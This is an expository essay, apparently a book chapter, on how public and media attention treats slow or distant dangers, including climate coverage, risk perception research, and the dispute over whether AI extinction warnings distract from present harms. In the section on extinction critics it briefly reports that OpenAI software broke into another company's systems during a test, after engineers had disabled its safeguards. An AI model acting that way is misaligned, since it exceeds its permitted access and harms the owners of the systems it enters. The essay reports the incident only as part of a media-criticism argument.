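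Hulme connects each of the last three surges to a UN climate conference: Copenhagen in 2009, Paris in 2015 and Glasgow in 2021. All three were held under the climate treaty that governments agreed in 1992, just after the first surge. An institution that dates from one period of attention has given the media a reason to return to the subject ever since. Downs expected institutions to keep working after the public looked away and allowed for sporadic revivals of interest, but he didn't suggest that the institutions might cause them. This is a good reason for a treaty on another distant danger to include regular high-level meetings with decisions to make.

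The model does not predict when a cycle will begin, how high attention will rise or how long it will last. Hulme was confident that more waves of climate coverage would come but left open what would set off the next one. People can also fit the same history to the model in different ways. Hulme counted four surges, while Koonin (2024) treated climate policy since the Paris Agreement as following Downs's five phases in *As ‘Climate Crisis’ inches through the ‘issue attention’ cycle*. A model that fits both readings can describe a decline afterwards, but it is little help to a campaigner who has to decide whether attention is at its peak.

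Some events don't follow the cycle. Peters and Hogwood observed that the Second World War could not be expected to fade just because people had tired of it. Public boredom will likewise no longer be the obstacle if a known but distant risk turns into a catastrophe.

### Who runs the institutions when attention fades

An institution founded when public attention peaks gets little of it for most of its existence. Culpepper found in his work on takeover rules that organised business has the most influence when public attention is low. He adds that political parties have few incentives to build expertise on a subject that voters and the media ignore, and that politicians rarely want a fight that will win them few votes. They therefore tend to leave the details to a committee of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned or were chosen by them.

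The Dutch Peters Committee of 1997 had the task of writing a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, the stock exchange and an association of listed companies had seats, and the unions had none. According to the review *Quiet politics*, companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but the managers who dominated it kept what they cared about most, their protections against hostile takeovers. A new safety body staffed mainly by the industry it oversees could fail in the same way, and few voters would notice.

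People who want to build institutions can also see an opening here, because businesses are not the only groups that can work quietly. In *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, Culpepper cites research on Danish trade unions that used the same methods as employers. Epidemiologists or nuclear engineers might likewise win useful rules that the public would never demonstrate for, especially where no industry stands to lose. Quiet arrangements, whether good or bad, can also last. In Ireland and Hungary, understandings between governments and multinational companies outlasted both the 2008 financial crisis and changes of government.

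This approach depends on politicians deferring to experts, and populist parties have attacked that deference. Publicity isn't a reliable remedy for capture either, because an industry can also use it to weaken safeguards against a future crisis. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe a loud campaign by German banks against EU capital requirements, which require banks to fund themselves partly with their owners' money so they can absorb losses. The banks won over other businesses and unions by arguing that smaller firms would find it harder to borrow, and the EU loosened the rules.

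Culpepper's own answer to capture is media coverage, which lets people with less money win by making the public care. Reporting duties can help draw coverage as well as keep officials informed, because a missed deadline or a critical annual report gives journalists something to cover. Switzerland goes further by letting citizens force a national vote. The collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 drew attention to how much its managers had been earning. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat" pay in 2006 and collected the required 100,000 signatures. In March 2013, more than eleven years after the scandal, 67.9% of voters approved it despite opposition from business.

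## The view that alarm sends effort to the wrong dangers

A government can respond to public anger by setting up an agency that lasts for decades and still spend the money on the wrong danger. Some critics of public alarm think frightened people misjudge the size of a risk and press officials to act on that mistake. Others, writing about AI, argue that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, which benefits the companies selling AI. Both groups assume that attention or money devoted to one danger is lost to another.

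### Dread and unfamiliarity

Risk experts tend to rank hazards by annual deaths. Laypeople use more criteria, as Slovic showed in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary and how soon the harm appears. Many of the ratings were correlated. When people thought a hazard was uncontrollable, for example, they usually also thought it could cause a catastrophe. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups correlated measures, reduced most of the variation to two dimensions.

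One dimension is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, unfairly distributed and able to kill many people at once, such as nuclear war. The other is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk". It is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do harm, such as many industrial chemicals. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, and unfamiliarity had less influence on what they wanted.

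Sandman's outrage factors overlap with much of what dread and familiarity cover, but separating these two dimensions helps explain why some distant dangers cause so little alarm. Delay makes a hazard such as topsoil loss less familiar without making it more dreaded.

Slovic's work also explains why the public can react strongly to an accident that hurts nobody. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that the operators don't understand the reactor. That reaction is a mistake if judged by the number of deaths, but it is reasonable if the operators really don't understand the reactor, since worse accidents may follow.

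### How alarm spreads from one event

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have large social and economic effects. They compared society to a stereo receiver. Information about a risk passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station drops some of the information, stresses other parts and adds an interpretation. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts, dramatic language and loaded words such as "dump" tend to raise concern.

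People then act on what they have heard, which has further effects. After a bacterial contamination, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power. Alarm can also increase physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

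The same stations can also make people less concerned. Kasperson and colleagues called this attenuation, and gave radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that aroused little interest.

Their best example of misdirected effort concerns ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concentrated on traces of it in food and groundwater because these intensely worried the public, although the agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

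Despite such examples, the paper rejects the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public sees a distorted one. It argues that technical assessments often count deaths and injuries but leave out lost trust, unfairness and economic damage, so public concern can correct them. Its list of events likely to cause great alarm includes the report that industrial chemicals were depleting the ozone layer. That alarm was justified, so we can't judge whether concern is warranted just from how it spread.

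### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein were more willing to call public alarm a mistake. Their paper *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) built on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge a risk more likely when vivid examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, repeated mention of a risk makes it seem more likely, which leads people to mention it even more.

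Cascades have an informational part and a reputational part. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others appear to believe. This can be reasonable, since someone who can't test the tap water may do well to learn from the neighbours. In a reputational cascade, people repeat the common belief to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. Each process strengthens the other, partly because people hear fewer reasons to doubt the belief when doubters keep quiet.

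Kuran and Sunstein used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start cascades that suit their aims. These include environmental activists, but also companies that publicise unusually large awards of damages because they want limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

Their longest example is Love Canal, the case that led to the Superfund law. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed after heavy rain in 1976, and tests found carcinogens in nearby basements at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening.

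In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a resident, read frightening stories in the local newspaper and began going door to door. The health department gave residents test results without explaining them, so people asked their neighbours what the numbers meant, and alarm spread quickly. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families.

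Scientists soon began to argue that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who agreed publicly risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 somebody leaked an unreviewed study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law later that year and by 1994 had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites.

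Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved Love Canal was ever a significant danger to anyone. Follow-up studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among residents, and other scientists discredited the chromosome study. Gibbs concluded instead that government protects people from poisoning only when those people force it to.

The evidence against the most frightening claims is strong, but it doesn't disprove them, because a study of a few hundred households can easily miss a modest rise in a rare disease. Even if people were wrong about Love Canal, that wouldn't prove the law was a mistake. It covered sites across the country, and the EPA had started drafting it before the 1978 publicity.

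### How wrong was the alarm over Alar?

Such disputes depend heavily on a single estimate, as the case of Alar shows. American growers sprayed this chemical on apples, and about 1% of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In 1989 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), extrapolated from unfinished animal tests and claimed that Alar would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported this in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. One worried caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump, and schools stopped serving apples.

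The EPA put the risk from Alar at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000. A United Nations panel thought even that was too high and found no danger to people. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market.

The NRDC's figure was about 60 times the EPA's final one. Even so, Kuran and Sunstein called the EPA's estimate "doubtless a nontrivial risk". They also cited a 1998 newspaper article in which David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued that solid science supported the alarm. A judge dismissed the growers' lawsuit over the broadcast because they could not prove its claims false.

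The NRDC had predicted between 4,700 and 6,200 cancers. The EPA's final estimate would reduce that to roughly 80 to 100. If most of those cancers were fatal, preventing them would be worth more than $500 million at the $7 million per life that Wiener gives, which is well above the Washington growers' loss. If the UN panel was right, withdrawing Alar prevented no cancers. Kuran and Sunstein doubted that the withdrawal would have passed a cost-benefit test, partly because more expensive apples might lead children to eat less fruit. Whether it would have passed depends mainly on whose estimate is right. Under any of the estimates, a safer chemical could have replaced Alar without a panic.

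### The trouble with ranking distant dangers

Kuran and Sunstein compared waste sites with tobacco, which then killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and with poor diet and inactivity, which killed about 300,000. They cited an estimate that the US government could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost by choosing its priorities better. They acknowledged in a footnote that some scholars distrust the figures behind such comparisons. The comparison also assumes that Congress would otherwise have spent the Superfund money on preventing smoking or improving diets. Congress might instead have spent it on something less useful, or not raised it at all.

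This kind of ranking works best for dangers that already kill people at a steady rate. Nobody can count the yearly deaths from a future pandemic or from loss of control over AI. Regulators who relied only on death records would put both at the bottom, even if there were good reasons to expect harm.

Another of their examples, the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800 near New York, looks different in hindsight. All 230 people on board died, and rumours of a bomb or missile spread. Kuran and Sunstein found indications that officials only pretended to take the rumours seriously, because a denial would have seemed callous. The government tightened airport security at a direct cost of about $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein warned that the measures might save no lives, and might cause deaths by making people drive instead of fly.

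Two years after their article appeared, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people in the attacks of September 11, 2001. So an alarm can begin with a mistake about one event and still concern a real danger. The attacks don't make terrorism a more likely cause of the 1996 crash, and they don't show that the new security measures were worth the money, since the measures had not stopped them.

### Shielding regulators from the public mood

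Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands. They proposed, among other reforms, peer review of the science behind regulations, cost-benefit analysis and a government website where people could look up the evidence on a risk. They argued that regulators with this protection could also work on serious risks that the public was ignoring. Their proposal therefore appeals both to people who worry about rare catastrophes and to people who think the public worries too much.

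They denied that choosing priorities was purely a technical matter, since people may reasonably object more to one risk than to another that kills just as many. But they wanted people to have accurate information when setting those priorities.

Slovic co-wrote the main democratic objection to Sunstein's later work along these lines, *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006). The paper argued that risk regulation also endorses some people's view of how society should live over other people's. Someone who opposes nuclear power may object to concentrated corporate power as much as to radiation, and a calculation of costs and lives leaves that disagreement out. Kahan and colleagues conceded that leaving it out might be the best defence of expert rule, since it could keep a divisive fight over values out of the law. They still wanted procedures that would let the public influence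 risk regulation while keeping it rational, but admitted that these would be hard to design.

Industry could also capture the agency, a risk that Culpepper's work points to. Scientific reviewers could reduce errors caused by panic and still depend on data from the companies they regulate. Publishing the evidence helps with both problems, because outsiders can then check the agency's reasoning without first having to alarm the public.

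### The charge that talk of AI extinction hides present harms

Critics of alarm about AI object partly to the motives behind it. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI executives play down current harms in a new way, by directing attention to future ones. He compares AI companies with American cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

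Kayser-Bril's main example is from 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules for the industry. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He also points out that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 Commission document on AI risks never mentioned the collapse of society.

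This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings weakened the law. ChatGPT appeared between the earlier documents and the speech and changed what many people thought AI could do. The act the EU adopted in 2024 still regulated high-risk uses such as hiring, and added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the narrative worked.

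The charge that alarm sends effort to the wrong dangers goes back to at least 2023. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about how the public discusses risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics think both sides of that argument overlook poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the contrast between utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes the dangers in those countries. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which caused harm before today's chatbots existed.

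Critics renewed their objections in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thought Coxon was sincere and did not accuse him of marketing. He objected that journalists asked too few questions about how AI would cause extinction, or about how another Anthropic employee had arrived at a probability of at least 10%. Ball argued that laws were urgently needed to address fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and political deepfakes. He cited the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who argues that extinction claims may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

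Ball also thinks these stories blame the wrong party. When OpenAI's software broke into another company's systems during a test, journalists wrote that it had "gone rogue". Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed OpenAI's security. Engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the software a route to the internet.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) says he thinks coverage of doomsday hides corruption, deregulation and the failure of American regulators. He accepts that people could use AI to make biological weapons or attack a power grid, but sees no evidence that software is about to become aware and kill everyone. However, the main arguments about loss of control concern what a system does and whether people can stop it, and they don't require the system to be aware.

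People who warn about extinction can reply that many of them gain nothing from the companies' success. Coxon gave up his job, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton no longer works at Google. ControlAI and PauseAI would be unlikely allies for a company seeking lighter rules. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole warning is a sales pitch, but it doesn't address Stilgoe's objection, because even a sincere warning can push other problems off the agenda.

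The two sets of concerns also overlap. A rule requiring AI companies to test software in secure conditions would address Mitchell's complaint about negligence and appeal to someone worried about losing control of AI. Rules on extinction and on stolen artwork have less in common, and a legislature might have to choose which to take up first.

### Is worry limited?

Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. She first used the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. It seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh found that economic worries displaced concern about climate change. People in Whitmarsh's study expressed the change as doubt that climate change was real or severe.

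COVID-19 was a harder test, because it threatened health and income at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, compared the answers that the same 1,858 British residents gave in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

The answers hardly changed. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was showed no significant difference. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. People were very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. When the question was about Britain alone, the two were almost level.

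People talked about climate change less than half as often, even though they didn't think it had become less serious. Evensen and colleagues also analysed nearly 124 million tweets from Britain, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% in the following months. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, too few to explain the fall just by adding to the number of tweets, although many tweets about the pandemic would not have used the word.

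The study is a limited test of worry because its questions were about whether climate change was real and serious, and people can believe a danger is serious without feeling anxious about it. Youth strikes and wildfires between the surveys may also have raised concern while the pandemic reduced it, though none of the climate news that respondents remembered was significantly related to changes in how severe they thought the problem was.

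Sisco and colleagues (2023) distinguish a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry. The British tweets could support a limit on attention even if the survey gives little support to a limit on worry. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, reports that worry about climate change did fall in some studies of the pandemic and during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed.

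Some studies even find that people who worry about one risk tend to worry about others. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, people who reacted more emotionally to the pandemic also tended to see more risk in climate change. But this compares different people, and some people worry about everything. Weber's hypothesis is about how a person's other worries change when a new one arises, so testing it requires surveying the same people repeatedly, as the British study did.

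### Do warnings about extinction distract readers?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

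The researchers assigned participants to a control group, which read nothing, or to groups that each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, another read about current harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the result.

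Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected those answers. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

| What participants judged | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
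|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
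| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. In the first experiment they increased concern about both, as if bad news about AI made the technology seem more dangerous in general. Across the groups in the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact.

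One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms lower, though the result only just missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Given these mixed results, Hoes and Gilardi could reasonably say they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, but that is a weaker claim than the title of their article suggests.

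Rating scales also make distraction hard to detect, because a participant can give every harm the top score, as in Gallup's question about worry. The researchers asked participants in the first two experiments to rank harms as well, but their published conclusion relies mainly on the ratings. Participants also answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of news.

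### Whether newsrooms and legislatures have limited room

Even a perfect survey experiment could not fully test whether alarm sends effort to the wrong dangers. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a newspaper has a limited number of reporters and a legislative committee has limited time for hearings. If an editor drops an investigation into hiring software to cover a warning about extinction, readers may never learn about the bias.

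The experiments could not measure this loss, because the researchers chose what everyone read. The comparison with people who read no headlines also does not show what happens when one story replaces another. Researchers would need records of coverage, hearings and laws to find out whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms or brings more reporters and lawmakers to AI as a whole.

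Public alarm about one danger does not always keep governments from acting on another. In a 1987 EPA study that Kuran and Sunstein cite, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of the thinning ozone layer. That year, the United States and other governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that destroy ozone. But mostly different officials handled the waste cleanup and the treaty negotiations. The same committees and technology reporters often deal with both present and future harms from AI, so these harms may compete more directly for attention.

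## How newsrooms and online platforms treat a slow danger

A warning about a slow danger usually begins as an expert report that few people outside the field read. Most of the public hear of it only if a journalist covers it or someone shares it online, and either way it competes with everything else that happened that day. Journalists and social media users tend to choose stories with a culprit, a conflict or a new development, and a report that sea levels are still rising at about the expected rate has none of these.

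### What gets a risk into the news

Kitzinger and Reilly (1997), in *The rise and fall of risk reporting*, interviewed journalists and their sources to find out why some risks become headline news. Their three cases were human genetics research, "mad cow disease" and "false memory syndrome", the disputed idea that therapy can lead adults to remember childhood abuse that never happened. The key factors they identified were competition between sources, journalists' training, newsworthiness, a story's existing momentum, and how news organisations divide up work. The seriousness of the risk is not among these factors, though it may influence some of them.

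News coverage of mad cow disease, for example, came and went. British vets identified the disease in 1986. Coverage surged in the spring of 1990, when a cat died of a similar illness and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. Interest then fell, although the number of infected cattle kept rising until 1992. The story returned in March 1996, when the government announced that eating infected beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease. In between, scientists could not say whether people were in danger, and reporters have little to write about when a question stays open for years.

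Coverage also depends on which reporters get the story, because news organisations divide their staff into beats such as science, business and politics. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, studied how the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* covered genetically modified crops from 1978 to 2004. They argue that while a government agency is handling a subject, science and business reporters write few stories about it, mostly in technical terms. If Congress or the White House takes it up, political reporters join in and look for conflict, and coverage grows. Politicians eventually hand the details back to an agency, and the subject returns to the science and business reporters. Their account gives Downs's cycle the mechanism that critics had said it lacked.

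It is also a problem for anyone who, like Kuran and Sunstein, wants experts to deal with distant risks out of the public eye. When a danger is left to an agency, the journalists who cover it are the ones least likely to get it onto the front page.

Newspapers and legislatures have limited room, so competition from other issues can keep even a good story from getting attention. Nisbet and Huge draw on the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued in 1988 that a few problems become famous and most get hardly any attention.

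Conflict helps an issue get coverage. Sightline, a think tank in the Pacific Northwest, described how climate coverage spiked in late 2009, around the Copenhagen conference and the release of climate scientists' private emails from a British university's server. In 2010 it fell to levels last seen in 2005. The emails gave reporters an accusation and named people to accuse, though they had no effect on global warming itself. Sightline's writer granted that "visibility is visibility" but suspected that such melodramatic side stories did more harm than good.

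### Equal time for unequal evidence

In a political dispute, fairness normally means giving the main sides roughly equal attention. False balance occurs when journalists do the same with a scientific question, such as how serious a danger is, even though the evidence strongly favours one side. A reporter on a deadline often can't check a technical claim and quotes somebody who disagrees instead.

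Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often newspapers gave both sides equal attention when covering climate change. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that contained the words "global warming", and read about every sixth of the 3,543 results, 636 in all. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were warming the planet. Almost 53% of those 340 gave both sides roughly equal attention. The rest presented only the case for human influence, gave both sides but stressed human influence, or stressed the doubts.

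In 1988 and 1989 the vast majority of newspaper stories stressed human influence on the climate. By 1990 a small group of sceptics had become well known, and government officials had replaced scientists as the most quoted sources. In 1995 the *Washington Post* quoted an astrophysicist who expected that by 2000 people would probably regard the greenhouse theory as the scientific gaffe of the century. Industry groups understood how useful such coverage was. In 1998 opponents of climate action drafted a plan for a $600,000 media campaign, with the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science as one measure of success.

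Boykoff and Boykoff also reported that 78% of stories about what to do gave equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. This complaint is weaker, because although scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, whether governments should force companies to cut them also depends on costs and values, and readers need to hear that argument. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that there was a false balance problem but objects that the paper confuses what the science says with what ought to be done.

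Researchers kept citing the 2004 study as if it described current reporting long after coverage had changed. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, sampled 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States from 2005 to 2019. They found 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change.

| How articles treated the human role in warming | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
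|---|---|---|
| Main or only emphasis | 41% | 90% |
| Equal weight with natural causes or sceptics | 53% | 6% |
| Doubtful or negligible | 6% | 4% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable. The later study covers more countries and includes letters and opinion pieces, and a fifth of its articles came from the *Guardian* and its Sunday sister paper. But both samples include the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and in the later one only 7% and 4% of their articles, respectively, gave the two sides equal weight. Outright doubt declined much less than equal weighting did. It was concentrated in a few conservative titles, including Canada's *National Post*, where a fifth of relevant articles treated the human role as negligible.

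Coverage in 2010, the year after the email affair, was also the least accurate of the fifteen years studied. That year, 82% of articles reflected the scientific consensus, compared with 96% in 2015. The affair briefly drew a great deal of attention to climate change, but it also helped sceptics. McAllister and colleagues also warn that opponents of climate policy have moved from denying the science to arguing against particular measures. A study of how newspapers explain the causes of warming can't detect that shift.

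Quoting both sides of a question is false balance only if experts have largely settled it. Researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, so a reporter who quotes both sides may be describing the field accurately.

### What each negative word does to a headline

An accurate article does little good if nobody opens it. Upworthy, an American website known for viral stories, ran experiments to find out which headlines made people click. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks.

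*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, with almost 54,000 headlines and more than 205 million views. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so each test compared wordings rather than subjects. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

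These percentages are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about three clicks per 10,000 views. Rewriting the whole headline could have a much larger effect. In one headline, Upworthy asked readers to imagine a rape at their workplace and a boss who tried to silence them, and 0.92% clicked. In another for the same story, it asked them to give up 12 minutes if they supported the troops, and 0.21% clicked. The first headline has a victim and a culprit, but a single pair isn't enough to prove that this is why it did better.

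Words associated with sadness in headlines raised the click rate. Words associated with fear lowered it, although the researchers had predicted they would raise it. Anger words had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered clicks, and they weakened the effect of negative words in the same headline. Some combinations of emotions, including outrage, went with more clicks, but only in exploratory analyses. A sad headline about someone a danger has already hurt may therefore attract more readers than a frightening one about what might happen to everybody.

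Upworthy probably did not assign headlines properly at random for about six months from June 2013, according to Matias (2024), one of the researchers who had published the site's archive. The likely cause was a server cache that showed every visitor the same headline until the cache expired. Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole's *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* put the number of tests at risk at 7,004, or 22% of the total. When Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests, the results were nearly identical.

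A more serious limitation is that Upworthy was an unusual site. It promoted itself as a source of positive news and relied on clickbait, which worked less well as readers got used to it. The experiments also don't show whether people would rather read about an asteroid or a murder.

Editors still write headlines to provoke a reaction. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 63,926 Chinese news headlines from January to September 2026 and found at least one identifiable manipulative device in 63.9% of them. This shows what editors believe will work, or what they do out of habit, but it doesn't measure how readers respond.

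### Why people share outrage

Anger and fear seem to matter more for sharing articles than for reading them. Robertson and colleagues suggest this is partly because clicking on an article is private, while sharing it tells other people something about the sharer.

The best-known evidence comes from William Brady and colleagues (2017), who studied more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling. Each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, according to a later study, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. The usual explanation is that moral language shows which group a person belongs to and emotion motivates people to share the message. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review,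 notes that such messages spread more among people with similar politics than across political lines. Campaigners who use this language could therefore reach many people who already agree with them.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) doubted that the 20% figure measured a real effect of the words. They tested whether a model based on the number of moral-emotional words could predict sharing in tweets that hadn't been used to build it. It did no better than an absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Moral language may still influence sharing, but a correlation in a huge set of tweets is poor evidence that it does, because popular accounts and controversial topics can produce the same pattern.

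Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the subject. In *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter*, tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got more retweets the more negative they were, while positive language made no difference. But *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, which looked at tweets about research papers, found that each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets and that negative words had no significant effect. An expert report on a slow danger probably circulates first among the kind of people who share research papers. The Ferguson findings would apply to it only if it became part of a political quarrel.

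There is firmer evidence that likes and shares teach people to express outrage. Brady and colleagues (2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged post were more likely to express outrage again later. Feedback had a similar effect in experiments with 240 participants. People also followed the norms around them, and feedback influenced them less in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common.

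*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* supports the general mechanism. Models developed to explain how animals learn from rewards also fit posting behaviour in four large datasets. In an experiment, changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting.

This doesn't prove that users become angrier, since they may only be learning what to write. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* found that people reported about a fifth of a standard deviation more outrage when they had been using Twitter, but angry people may also be more inclined to open it. The content may also contribute to the outrage. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a 2024 review, reports that immoral acts people learn about online provoke more outrage than those they see in person, and suggests that the online ones are more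 extreme.

Moral outrage requires someone to blame, so people who post about climate change may learn from the likes they receive to write about oil executives instead of rising temperatures.

### How quickly topics come and go

A warning that does spread online may not hold people's attention for long. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast popular topics rise and fall, using Twitter data from 2013 to 2016, Google searches, 40 years of cinema ticket sales and a century of books. Hashtags that reached Twitter's top 50 stayed there for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Topics gained and lost popularity faster, but their peaks did not get higher.

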